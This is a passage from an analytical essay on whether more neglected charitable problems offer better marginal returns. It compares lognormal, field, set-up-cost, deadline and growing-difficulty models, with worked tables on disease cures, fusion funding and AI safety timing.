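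This complicates comparisons between problems. In the earlier example, $10 million had been spent on the first disease and $10 billion on the second. Suppose *a* is 1 for both. If the donor thought the first disease would be very hard to cure, with *b* at $10 billion, and the second fairly easy, with *b* at $10 million, then *b* + *z* is $10.01 billion in both cases. The next dollar is equally likely to cure either disease, even though the first is a thousand times more neglected. A problem that always looked hard can therefore have the same prospects as one that looked easy but remains unsolved after a great deal of work.

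In the last row of the table, the unknown constant is the chance of success per percentage increase in cumulative effort, as in two of Davidson's three versions. Each percentage increase takes more effort than the one before, which by itself gives the one-over-effort law. Every failure also lowers the estimated chance per increase, so the hazard rate falls faster than 1/*z* and tractability declines as a problem becomes crowded. In the box model, tractability rises. Whether the simple rule overstates or understates the case for neglected problems therefore depends partly on whether the donor believes in an upper bound.

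On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Epoch AI's summary criticized the assumption of a constant rate, arguing that independent trials with a fixed chance of success describe only very short stretches of work, such as Edison's experiments, and not the whole history of attempts to make something. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, but expects other models to change his forecast by less than a factor of two if they start from the same views about initial difficulty and learning from failure. This is persuasive for a forecast of the next few years, since all the models have to fit the same record up to now. It is less helpful for estimating how returns change over a 100-fold range of effort, where the table shows the models diverging.

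Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a researcher who divides effort among several approaches. Only good approaches can succeed, and the rate at which they do depends on the problem's unknown difficulty. When an approach fails, the researcher can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard, and the best search alternates between new approaches and old ones. If most of the $10 billion spent on the second disease went into a single approach, the failure may be better evidence that the approach was bad than that the disease is hard to cure, and a donor who wants to fund a different approach should discount the $10 billion accordingly.

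### Far below the expected difficulty

A lognormal prior, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, is probably closer than a box to what many people believe. If the median is $1 billion and the spread is one order of magnitude, the donor sees about a 95% chance that the difficulty is between $11 million and $91 billion. Even with this much uncertainty, the hazard rate falls only about 7-fold as effort grows 100-fold, from $10 million to $1 billion.

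Moving from $10 million to $1 billion has three effects:

- The height of the bell curve rises 7.4-fold, because $1 billion is at its peak and $10 million is out in the tail.
- The chance that the problem is still unsolved falls from 98% to 50%, which roughly doubles the hazard rate.
- *z* rises 100-fold, which on its own would cut the hazard rate 100-fold.

The first two effects together raise the hazard rate about 14-fold, so overall it falls 7-fold rather than the possible 100-fold. From $1 billion to $100 billion, the height of the curve instead lowers the hazard rate, which falls 34-fold overall.

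Far enough below the median, the bell curve rises so steeply that it outweighs the division by *z*, and the next dollar's chance of solving the problem increases with spending. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the hazard rate peaks about 2.3 orders below the median, at roughly $5 million. At $100,000 it is a quarter of its peak. Someone choosing between two such problems should therefore prefer one with $5 million already spent on it to one with $100,000. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fits lognormal curves to the time before newer facts in a database replace old ones, and finds that the hazard rate there also rises and then falls, with most of the observed range on the falling side.

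A normal distribution on the dollar scale itself would be much worse for the heuristic. Its hazard rate keeps rising, so the donor grows more confident that the next attempt will succeed the longer people fail. Davidson considers this unreasonable after, say, 500 years of sustained effort.

### When people know the minimum cost

Sometimes people know enough to rule out cheap solutions. Cotton-Barratt's example is a vaccine for COVID-19. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine, so the problem could hardly have been more neglected. If returns were logarithmic, going from $1 million to $2 million would have been as likely to solve it as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, at a hundred-thousandth of the cost. But $2 million couldn't have paid to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, so the first increase would have done almost nothing,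 while the second could have made a real difference.

Cotton-Barratt adds that early work is often valuable because it encourages others to spend more later, which may restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. With COVID-19, far more than $2 million was obviously coming anyway. An early donor was therefore adding to that much larger total, and the small sum spent so far was a poor measure of how crowded the problem would be.

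The minimum is less obvious when a problem has several parts that researchers must all solve. Davidson works out a case where each part is independent, has resisted 64 years of effort, and follows Laplace's rule:

| Parts still unsolved | Chance of solving them all in the next 16 years | Chance of solving them all in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

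About six times as many years give three times the chance of success if one part is missing, and nearly 30 times the chance if three are. Returns increase at first because a little progress on one part is useless without the others. Davidson calls the assumption of independence aggressive because, under it, people who have solved many parts can't infer that the last few will be easy. In his models where researchers solve the parts one after another, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, these models agree with his simpler one to within a factor of two, because by then, for all the forecaster knows, only one part remains. The exception to the heuristic is therefore strongest when people can see that several parts are missing.

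### How wide the uncertainty is, and where present effort falls

In the basic three-factor framework, a donor who knows a problem's scale and neglectedness needs only the average of their beliefs about its tractability, not the spread. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calls this "technically correct but quite misleading", because the average tractability of an all-or-nothing problem depends on the spread of beliefs about its difficulty. When effort is far below the median difficulty, the problem looks more tractable the less the donor knows about how hard it is. For example, a donor might have a lognormal prior with a median of $1 billion for a problem that is still unsolved after $10 million of effort. The chance that doubling effort to $20 million solves it is 0.03% if the prior has a spread of half an order of magnitude, 2.2% if the spread is one order, and 4.7% if it is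 two.

The width of the prior also determines how much neglectedness matters. With a spread of half an order of magnitude, the hazard rate rises 60-fold between $10 million and $1 billion, the opposite of what the heuristic implies. With a spread of two orders it falls 36-fold, and with three orders 54-fold. A lognormal prior needs a spread of about 1.3 orders to just pass Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, and at that spread the hazard rate falls 16-fold. So if a prior passes the test, we can be fairly confident that the hazard rate falls over this range, but the size of the fall is still uncertain by a factor of six.

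Where current effort falls on the curve matters just as much, unless the curve is very wide. The next table shows how many times as likely the next dollar is to cure the neglected disease as the crowded one, if both have the same lognormal prior. The simple rule gives 1,000.

| Spread | Median difficulty $1 billion | Median difficulty $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 36 | 0.03 |
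| Two orders | 250 | 61 |
| Three orders | 420 | 240 |

With a spread of one order of magnitude, raising the median difficulty from $1 billion to $1 trillion turns a 36-fold advantage for the neglected disease into a 37-fold advantage for the crowded one. At the higher median, both diseases have received far less effort than they are likely to need, but the crowded one is much closer. With a spread of three orders, the same increase still leaves the neglected disease ahead by a factor in the hundreds. A donor who is that unsure can use the heuristic without a good estimate of the median, but one who can estimate the difficulty to within about an order of magnitude should use that estimate instead.

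## One breakthrough or many small gains: models of a whole research field

So far, each problem has had a single solution that was worth nothing until somebody found it. But many of the problems that donors fund can be solved in parts. Cancer research, for example, contains a huge number of separate questions, and answering one can do some good even if nobody answers the rest.

Returns across a field like this may also be logarithmic, because people solve the easier problems first and each success tends to take more work than the last. For a single all-or-nothing problem, the smooth curve comes only from uncertainty about the difficulty, but someone who knew the difficulty of every problem in a field would still see much the same curve. The field's curve therefore describes ex post returns as well as ex ante ones, and researchers can test it against the field's history.

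### Cotton-Barratt's field model

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, has research fields mainly in mind, but also lobbying for a range of related policies, or a series of improvements in an industry. The problems have to be one-off and not too similar to each other. He makes three further assumptions:

- Their difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems aren't systematically worth more or less than easier ones.
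- The benefits aren't too heavy-tailed, so no single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each, ten that take about 10, ten that take about 100, and so on. If people start with the easiest, they spend about 10 units on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. Each group yields roughly the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort.

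More generally, let *n* be the number of problems for each unit of ln *D*, and *b* their average benefit. By the time people have solved everything easier than *D*, they have spent about *z* = *nD*. The next problem costs *D*, which is *z*/*n*, and brings *b* on average, so

marginal return at *z* = *b*/*D* = *nb*/*z*

This is the one-over-effort law again, with constant tractability. In the box model, tractability rises as people fail, but here they have been solving problems all along, so there is no long period of failure to learn from.

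Working from the easiest problem upwards suits people who know how hard the problems are but not what they are worth. If they knew both, they would start with the problem with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. At any time they would have solved every problem with a ratio above some cut-off, and that cut-off would be their marginal return. Adding up the costs of those problems shows that the cut-off is also *nb*/*z*. In the middle of the range, perfect knowledge therefore doesn't change the marginal return at a given level of effort. It only raises the total benefit by a fixed amount. If half the problems were worth ten times as much as the other half, knowing which were which would help as much as 47% more effort.

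People who knew nothing about the problems would work on all of them in parallel, with equal effort on each. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems of equal benefit, where the easiest has a difficulty of 1 and each is 1.05 times as hard as the last. The hardest has a difficulty of 125, and solving all 100 takes about 2,610 units. His figure of 2,484 leaves out the hardest problem. The table compares working in parallel with working on the easiest problems first, which is also the best-ratio order here because the benefits are equal.

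| Effort so far | Problems solved, easiest first | Cost of the next one | Problems solved, all in parallel | Cost of the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

With logarithmic returns, the next problem should take five times as many resources to solve at 1,000 units as at 200, and twice as many at 2,000 as at 1,000. Solving the easiest problems first comes close to this, with factors of 4.5 and 2.0. When problems are worked on in parallel, marginal returns fall by a factor of about 4 between 200 and 1,000 units, and by only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000.

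Returns fall more slowly when problems are worked on in parallel, because fewer problems remain to share the effort. The effect is smaller when a field is further from finished. With 200 problems instead of 100, returns fall by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the effect is mostly an artefact, because the number of open questions in a field usually grows as people work on it. He allows that it might be real in a few cases, such as the classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians set out to list all the building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. His point about the parallel order is fair, but it doesn't restore the logarithm, because if some of the new questions are easy, they also make returns fall more slowly.

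The law also fails at the start and end of a field, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. In the spreadsheet, where problems are solved from easiest to hardest, the next problem takes only about twice as much to solve after 20 units as at the start. A donor would therefore be badly wrong to treat a field with 1 unit behind it as 20 times better than one with 20 units. After 2,610 units, there is nothing left to solve. He still uses the logarithm when he wants a fast answer or can't tell how far a field has progressed.

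### If harder problems are worth more

The assumption that benefit doesn't depend on difficulty has a large effect. The next table shows the results when benefit can vary with difficulty, for a field where people solve the easiest problems first and each tenfold range of difficulty contains the same number of problems.

| Average benefit of a problem ten times as hard | How total benefit grows with effort | Fall in marginal return when effort grows 100-fold |
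|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | In proportion to effort | None |
| 3.2 times as much | As the square root of effort | 10-fold |
| Twice as much | As effort to the power 0.3 | 25-fold |
| The same | As the logarithm of effort | 100-fold |
| A tenth as much | Towards a ceiling, with the shortfall proportional to 1/effort | 10,000-fold |

Apart from the third row, these are the four curves that gave such different answers for the two diseases at the start. Choosing between them requires knowing how benefit varies with difficulty in the field. Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits, which would make neglected fields even better than the simple rule implies. But the hard problems on any real list are probably worth more than average, because few people bother to write down a problem that is both very hard and nearly worthless.

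The marginal return also depends on how many problems there are at each level of difficulty. If each tenfold range of difficulty holds twice as many problems as the one below, people stay longer at each level before moving up, and a 100-fold increase in effort cuts the marginal return 34-fold.

Fields also differ in size. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that the money already in a cause is only a proxy for whether promising opportunities remain, and that the relationship between the two differs in scale and shape across causes. In the field model, a cause with ten times as many problems at every level of difficulty has ten times the *n*, so it offers the same marginal return as the smaller cause when it has received ten times the effort.

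### Does the model assume its conclusion?

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers how much a plan improves when someone thinks harder about it without collecting new data. In one of its models, people start with the most promising lines of inquiry and move on to ones that are many orders of magnitude less promising. Progress then approaches a ceiling, which is even worse than logarithmic. The post criticises this low-hanging-fruit model because it largely "assumes the conclusion". Returns diminish because the modeller has put in lines of inquiry that get steadily worse.

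Part of this criticism applies to Cotton-Barratt's field model. He assumes that difficulties range over orders of magnitude while benefits don't increase in proportion, and diminishing returns follow with little further argument. He could defend a wide spread for a single problem as a description of ignorance, but in a field the spread of difficulties is a fact about the problems, and a donor's ignorance doesn't make them evenly spread. The assumption does have content, though, because someone could test it by recording the effort and benefit of each solved problem.

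The same post describes a route to the logarithm that doesn't need a supply of easy problems. Someone who plans several steps ahead has to search a tree of possibilities. With *m* options at each step, there are *m*^*j* possible plans of *j* steps, so a search with effort *z* reaches a depth of about

*j* = ln *z* / ln *m*

If each extra step improves the plan by the same amount, returns are logarithmic. Good judgement about which branches to ignore makes the search much faster, but returns stay logarithmic. For example, someone who narrows ten options to two at each step can plan one more step with each doubling of effort, instead of 0.3 of a step. Combining components gives a similar result, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components in each one.

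Even trial and error can have this shape. Suppose a researcher generates *N* proposals at random and can always recognise the best. For any positive number *t*,

expected quality of the best ≤ (ln *N* + ln *M*(*t*)) / *t*

where *M*(*t*) is the average of *e*^(*t* × quality) over all possible proposals. If *M*(*t*) is finite for some *t*, the expected quality of the best proposal can't grow faster than the logarithm of *N*. With a normal distribution it grows more slowly still, at about the square root of the logarithm. The best of 1,000 proposals should be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The limit disappears if the distribution has a heavy enough tail, because a few proposals are then so good that it pays to keep looking for them.

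These accounts explain why returns might diminish even where nobody has already taken the best opportunities. However, the tree model makes benefit grow logarithmically with effort only if each level of depth adds the same amount, and the post acknowledges that this assumption matters. If each level instead added a fixed percentage more than the one before, total benefit would grow roughly as a power of effort. The accounts also leave out new evidence, which the post says should help more than very long reflection, so they probably fit planning and design better than experimental science.

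### When the benefit comes only at the end

Critics of the heuristic use the term "clustered value" for problems where nearly all the benefit comes when the last part is finished, such as eliminating an infectious disease or developing a vaccine. They argue that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to these problems. People may do the easy parts first, but someone has to do the hard parts too, so every hour of the necessary work is worth the same.

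This is correct if people know the difficulty. Suppose a problem takes exactly 1,000 units and people will spend exactly that. If anyone withdraws a unit, whether the first or the last, the problem stays unsolved. All 1,000 units are equally necessary, so the early ones shouldn't get more credit.

Now suppose the difficulty has a log-uniform prior between 1 and 10,000 units, and a donor adds one unit to whatever everyone else will spend in total. That unit determines whether the problem is solved only if the difficulty lies just above the others' total. The chance of this is about 1% if the others will spend 10 units, and about 0.01% if they will spend 1,000. The chance is the same whether the donor's unit comes first or last. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the same set-up.

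The critics are therefore right about the order of work within a problem, but the heuristic compares the totals spent on different problems. When the difficulty is uncertain enough, the one-over-effort law again holds in expectation, even though every unit of effort proves equally necessary in hindsight. The objection still holds when people can estimate the difficulty fairly well, which is also when the narrower priors favored crowded problems.

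Many problems fall between the two extremes. Halving the cases of a disease does about half the good of preventing them all, but eliminating the disease also means nobody has to pay for prevention again. A donor could value the gradual reduction in cases with the field model and the final elimination with the box model. Cotton-Barratt suggests such a hybrid might work better for fields where one discovery is worth far more than the others.

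### Set-up costs and learning

A different challenge is that returns may increase, at least at first. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding animal welfare issues that almost nobody was working on, such as baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes. He saw this neglect as an advantage until he considered what starting work on them would involve. The first people to work on such a cause must learn the subject from scratch, found an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Someone funding suicide hotlines can give to an existing charity with experienced staff.

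Suppose a cause costs *F* to set up, achieves nothing before that, and has logarithmic returns afterwards, so that total spending of *z* produces a benefit of *k* ln(*z*/*F*). A donor who gives less than *F* to an untouched cause achieves nothing unless others follow. A donor who gives a larger sum *G* gets an average benefit of *k* ln(*G*/*F*)/*G* per dollar. This average is highest when *G* = *eF*, about 2.7 times the set-up cost, where it equals the marginal return on a similar cause that has already received the same amount.

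If the set-up cost is $1 million, a donor with $2.7 million should therefore prefer the untouched cause to any similar cause that has already received more than $2.7 million. Set-up costs are a serious problem for small donors and very new causes, but they don't affect a choice between a cause that has received $10 million and one that has received $10 billion, unless they run to millions of dollars. Šimčikas also considers his argument minor and thinks the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh it.

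Groundwork can take many more resources than founding an organisation. In some fields, people need years of surveys and trials before they can tell which opportunities are easy, and a new instrument may make hundreds of problems easier at once. The field model leaves this out because it treats difficulties as fixed.

In a post on the EA Forum, Feng argues that most returns follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He thinks the neglectedness heuristic works for things like bednets, where each one does good independently of the rest, but not where infrastructure and experience make later spending more effective. His main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar panels still generate only about 7% of the world's electricity.

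Those figures show that solar has room to grow, but not that the next dollar does more than the last. Falling costs are better evidence of that. If every doubling of production cut the cost of a panel by 20%, a dollar would buy 25% more panels after each doubling, so a donor who only wanted panels on roofs would get increasing returns as the industry became more crowded. But a donor who wanted to make panels cheaper would get diminishing returns, because they would have to raise total production by some percentage, which costs more as the industry grows.

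### Why charities might stay too small

Competition gives economists a reason to expect firms to leave the rising part of the curve. If a firm's costs per unit fall as it grows, it can expand, undercut its rivals and take their customers until growth no longer lowers those costs. Where several firms survive, their returns are probably constant or diminishing. The exception is a natural monopoly, where costs per unit keep falling until only one firm is left.

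Charities are under less pressure of this kind. A malaria charity whose donors compare the cost of saving a life might be able to borrow money to expand, then attract more donations because its costs were lower. A climate research institute would find it hard to measure its returns, and harder to convince donors that growing would make it more effective, so it could stay too small for years.

This removes one reason to expect diminishing returns among charities, but it doesn't show that increasing returns are common. The argument is also about the size of an organisation, while neglectedness measures the size of a whole cause, and a crowded cause might consist of many charities that are each too small.

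Returns can't increase forever either. A charity that could always save a life for $100 would need only $1 trillion to save ten billion people, which is more than are alive. Returns have to diminish at some scale, although a given cause may still be far from that point.

### Thresholds in politics

The most plausible cases of increasing returns at a large scale are political, because laws and institutions may not change at all until enough people push for it. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who can each fund either an ordinary programme or a systemic one. The ordinary programme produces 0.6 units of good if one of them funds it and 1 unit if both do. The systemic programme produces nothing with one donor and 2 units with both.

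Alice and Bob do best by funding the systemic programme together. But if they assume that returns always diminish, they may not consider what a larger sum could do, and so pick the ordinary programme and get half as much. They don't need much trust in each other in this example, because Alice does better in expectation with the systemic programme as long as she thinks Bob has more than a 22% chance of choosing it. This fits Broi's diagnosis that the failure comes from overlooking the systemic programme's value, and that the lack of coordination is only a consequence.

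The example depends on both donors knowing where the threshold is. Broi concedes that people usually don't know this, and that expected returns may then diminish even though actual returns jump. Campaigners may know exactly how many votes a bill needs but not know, even to within a factor of ten, how much money it will take to win them. If so, the box model applies to the campaign just as it does to a research problem. Broi also finds it hard to name an uncontroversial case of increasing returns, and doesn't think a presidential campaign that already has plenty of money is one.

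When people do know roughly where the threshold is, the heuristic is a poor guide. A donor who always funds the best immediate opportunity has no reason to save money for a larger effort, or to find out how much other donors could contribute to one.

Broi adds that small improvements can make a larger change harder to achieve. If a charity provides a service that the state should provide, the people most likely to lobby the government may switch to the charity and stop lobbying. Neither the box model nor the field model allows for this, because in both, work on one problem doesn't change the difficulty of any other.

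## Future spending, deadlines and problems that grow

In the box model, a donor divides by the effort already spent on a problem, but most of the effort that a new dollar adds to may come later. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by current yearly spending and admits that it has no general way to account for some problems getting much more effort later than others. Its article *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* instead defines neglectedness by how much effort others will put in. According to Feng, people link the two measures by assuming that if a problem is neglected now, others are unlikely to put much into it later, so a donor's money probably won't duplicate theirs.

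The choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose people have spent $10 billion on each of two problems, but spending has grown by 2% a year on one and 20% a year on the other, and will keep growing at those rates.

| Measure of effort | Slow-growing problem | Fast-growing problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far | $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 |
| Present yearly spending | $200 million | $1.7 billion | 8.5 |
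| Total 20 years from now | $15 billion | $383 billion | 26 |

Which row the donor should use depends on what would happen to the problem without the donor's money.

### A solution that would come anyway

When people would solve a problem eventually anyway, an extra dollar brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt estimates what this is worth, assuming other funders don't change their plans. If people are spending *R* a year when cumulative effort reaches *D*, the solution comes 1/*R* of a year earlier.

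For a problem that gets $5 billion a year, one dollar saves about six thousandths of a second. If the solution is worth $1 trillion a year, that time is worth $200.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, uses the same logic for research and development as a whole. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on it, and productivity at the frontier grows by 1% a year. An extra $20 billion is a hundredth of a year's spending, so it should bring a hundredth of a year's growth and raise incomes in all later years by 0.01%.

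The $200 has to come down, because the solution may never arrive, and if it does, it may come when yearly spending is much higher. Let *p* be the chance of success by the time cumulative effort reaches *y*, *B* the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* the present yearly effort and *f* its growth rate. Cotton-Barratt's estimate then takes three steps:

1. Cumulative effort also grows at *f*, so its logarithm rises by *f* each year. The box spreads the chance *p* evenly over a logarithmic distance of ln(*y*/*z*), so the chance of a solution in any one year is *pf*/ln(*y*/*z*).
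2. In *n* years, people will be spending *Re*^(*fn*) a year. If the solution comes then, today's dollar is worth *B*/(*Re*^(*fn*)).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future years brings in the sum of *e*^(−*fn*), which is about 1/*f*.

The *f* in the first step cancels the 1/*f* in the third, which leaves

expected benefit of an extra dollar = *pB* / (*R* ln(*y*/*z*))

The exact answer is smaller by a factor of 1 − *z*/*y*, which takes off only 1% if *y* is 100 times *z*.

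Faster growth in spending makes a solution more likely in any given year, but it also makes the extra dollar a smaller part of that year's spending. If there is a 50% chance of solving the problem by the time effort reaches 100 times its present level, the yearly chance is 0.54% when spending grows by 5% a year and 1.09% when it grows by 10%. The speed-ups from the extra dollar, added up over all the years, are half as large at 10% growth, so the expected speed-up is the same.

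The growth rate cancels only because the formula contains *R*. Since *R* is about *fz*, a donor who divided by the past total *z* would also have to divide by *f*. People have spent the same on both problems in the table, but if everything else is equal, a dollar does 8.5 times as much for the slow-growing one. Present yearly spending is therefore the right measure when the problem would be solved anyway.

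Cotton-Barratt's formula for a single funder, *kB*/*z*, differs because it compares spending a dollar now with spending the same dollar a year later, so the dollar gives only one year's head start. When other people provide the rest of the money, an extra dollar keeps total spending higher until the problem is solved, and its effect adds up to about 1/*f* years of head start. With 5% growth, this makes the dollar 20 times as valuable.

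The cancellation also requires that *B* have the same present value in every year. Cotton-Barratt considers this plausible for discoveries that raise output by a fixed percentage, since their value grows with the economy. If the present value of *B* instead falls at a rate *r*, the donor has to multiply the estimate by *f*/(*f* + *r*), so the estimate depends on growth again.

### What an extra dollar does for fusion

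Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to nuclear fusion. He put yearly effort at $5 billion, which is more than the $1.5 billion he found for current spending because he wanted to include work that doesn't appear in budgets. The benefit, $1 trillion a year, was a guess at a little over 1% of the world economy. He assumed a 50% chance of success by the time people had spent 100 times as much as they had so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so

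0.5 × $1,000 billion / ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22 of benefit per dollar

He took this as a sign that society may be spending far too little on fusion and that a more careful calculation might be worthwhile. The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

| Change to the estimate | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| The 50% chance requires 10,000 times past effort, not 100 | $11 |
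| The chance by 100 times past effort is 10%, not 50% | $4 |
| The benefit is $100 billion a year | $2 |
| Yearly effort is $1.5 billion | $72 |
| The present value of the benefit falls by 3% a year, with spending growing by 5% | $14 |
| No solution can come in the next 20 years, with spending growing by 5% | $10 |

The required effort is the hardest input to guess, but a 100-fold error in it only halves the answer, because the formula uses its logarithm. An error in *B* or *R* changes the answer by the same factor, so a donor would do better to spend time estimating those.

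The last row qualifies the earlier argument that it hardly matters if a solution is obviously not close. With 5% growth, nearly 40% of the $22 comes from the next ten years, even though the chance of a solution in that time is only about 5%. Yearly spending is lowest in those years, and a dollar saves the most time. If the donor rules out a solution in the next 20 years and moves that probability later, the estimate falls by more than half. The simple formula therefore suits problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two, even if they probably won't.

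An extra dollar also frees a dollar that someone would otherwise have spent just before the problem was solved. If that money is 80% as useful in someone else's hands, spending grows by 5% a year and interest is 3%, the freed dollar adds about 14 cents to the $22. Cotton-Barratt thinks this effect will rarely change an answer by more than a factor of two, and that it matters most when the problem is likely to be solved soon.

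### A solution that has to come in time

A solution to a deadline problem has value only if it comes before some date or event. Finishing a week earlier doesn't help deflect an asteroid if the work would have been done in time anyway, or if it would still be too late. Success depends on whether total effort reaches *D* by the deadline.

A donor should therefore divide by everything that others will have spent by then, including what they have already spent. If that total is *T*, and the problem is still unsolved after *z* of effort, then

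added chance of success per dollar = 1 / (*T* ln(*y*/*z*))

Suppose people have spent $1 billion and will spend another $29 billion before the deadline. A donor's extra dollar is then added to a total of $30 billion, so it is worth a thirtieth of what the donor would calculate from past spending alone. With an upper bound of $1 trillion, an extra $1 million raises the chance of success by about 5 in a million instead of 145. Others have a 49% chance of solving the problem in time without the donor.

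The size of the error depends on how fast spending grows and how far away the deadline is. The next table shows how many times too high a donor's estimate will be if they divide by past effort.

| Growth of cumulative effort | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 10 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 20% a year | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 40% a year | 5.4 | 29 | 840 |

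Past effort is a good enough substitute for future effort when a field grows slowly. In a fast-growing field, relying on it can make a problem look neglected even though the problem will be among the most crowded by the time it matters. Scale and effort also have to cover the same period, so it is a similar mistake to count the harm a risk could do over a century but only one year of the spending against it.

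The first and last dollars before the deadline again count equally, but a donor who can wait has an advantage. If the problem is still unsolved when others have spent $30 billion, an extra $1 million has about a 9.5 in a million chance of solving it, almost twice the chance if the donor commits the money today. If others have already solved it, which happens about half the time, the donor keeps the money. This assumes late money is as easy to use as early money, which often isn't true.

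People can easily overestimate their effect on a problem with a deadline if they rely on a single best guess of its difficulty. Someone who believes that the problem will take $30.5 billion, and that others will spend $30 billion, will think another $1 billion turns certain failure into success. With a log-uniform prior from $1 billion to $1 trillion, that $1 billion raises the chance of success from 49.2% to 49.7%, so the point estimate exaggerates its value by a factor of about 200.

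Cotton-Barratt has replied that a point estimate can also make work look worse than it is. If the best guess were $100 billion, the extra $1 billion would still add the same half a percentage point to the chance of a solution in time, because the problem may be easier than the best guess. Judged by the best guess alone, the money would seem useless, because $31 billion is far too little. It would be worth giving if a solution in time is worth more than about $210 billion, even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

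### When nobody knows the date

A donor who is unsure how much others will spend should average 1/*T* rather than *T*, where *T* is the total effort by the deadline. Suppose *T* is equally likely to be $2 billion or $58 billion. A dollar has 29 times as much effect in the first case as in the second, and its average effect is the same as if the total were certain to be $3.9 billion, far below the average total of $30 billion.

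The date of the deadline is often the main reason that *T* is uncertain. Suppose the deadline has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, so the average wait is 1/*h* years. If cumulative effort grows at a steady rate, averaging over all possible dates gives

added chance of success per dollar = 1 / ([*z* + *R*/*h*] ln(*y*/*z*))

The donor divides by past spending plus current yearly spending times the average wait until the deadline. For example, if people have spent $1 billion and the total grows by 20% a year, current spending is about $180 million a year. With an average wait of 20 years, the donor should divide by $4.6 billion. If the deadline were certain to come in exactly 20 years, the donor would divide by $38 billion. Uncertainty about the date makes an extra dollar about eight times as valuable, because the deadline may come while the field is still small.

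An unknown deadline is also much like the speed-up case. Solving the problem a day sooner helps if the deadline turns out to fall on that day, so each day gained has some expected value.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this kind of reasoning to choose between two types of AI safety work. One would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years, and the other if it arrived 20 to 70 years out. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three ratios. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that late arrival would allow 10 times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by this estimate extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less likely.

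This result is weak because the individual answers varied so much. The lowest answers to all three questions give a ratio of 0.12, and the highest give 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. His more modest claim, that neither scenario is better by several orders of magnitude, still holds.

His second model makes the opposite assumption about other people's spending. A 1% increase in the work done so far raises all later totals by 1%, perhaps because early researchers attract others. The extra chance of success is then the same however long the field keeps growing, so the right denominator is again past effort. The median estimate was that the late scenario had already received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and favours the late scenario by a factor of about 1.5. The donor therefore needs to know both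 how large later spending will be and how much today's spending determines it.

### Problems that get harder

So far, *D* has been unknown but fixed. But some problems get harder while people work on them. For example, bacteria evolve resistance while chemists look for new antibiotics, and a method for making AI systems safe may have to work on increasingly capable ones.

Suppose difficulty grows at a rate *g* and cumulative effort at a rate *f*. On a logarithmic scale, people then close the gap between them at *f* − *g* a year, and with a log-uniform prior the yearly chance of a solution is

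(*f* − *g*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

If effort grows by 10% a year and difficulty by 5%, people make progress half as fast as they would on a fixed problem. The table shows what this means for a donor whose gift equals 1% of all past effort, if the difficulty could be up to 1,000 times past effort and the solution comes soon.

| Growth of effort | Growth of difficulty | Chance of a solution per year | Time the gift saves |
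|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1.4% | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 9% | 0.14% | 1 year |
| 10% | 12% | None | None |

As difficulty grows faster, a solution becomes less likely in any one year, but the gift saves more time if the problem is solved. In the first three rows these two effects cancel, so the expected benefit of an extra dollar is still *pB*/(*R* ln(*y*/*z*)). In these cases, an extra dollar is worth as much on a problem that keeps getting harder as on one whose difficulty is fixed, so growing difficulty alone is not a reason for a donor to give up on a problem.

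Once difficulty grows faster than effort, the gap widens, and a problem that is still unsolved will stay unsolved. An extra dollar is then useful only if it speeds up the growth of effort or slows the growth of the problem. This weakens the neglectedness heuristic, because problems with little funding may also be those where funding grows too slowly to catch up. A donor who doesn't know the problem's growth rate, *g*, can multiply the usual estimate by the chance that effort's growth rate, *f*, is greater than *g*. If that chance is 10% for a neglected problem and 90% for a crowded one, the neglected problem's advantage shrinks by a factor of nine.

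### Work that goes out of date

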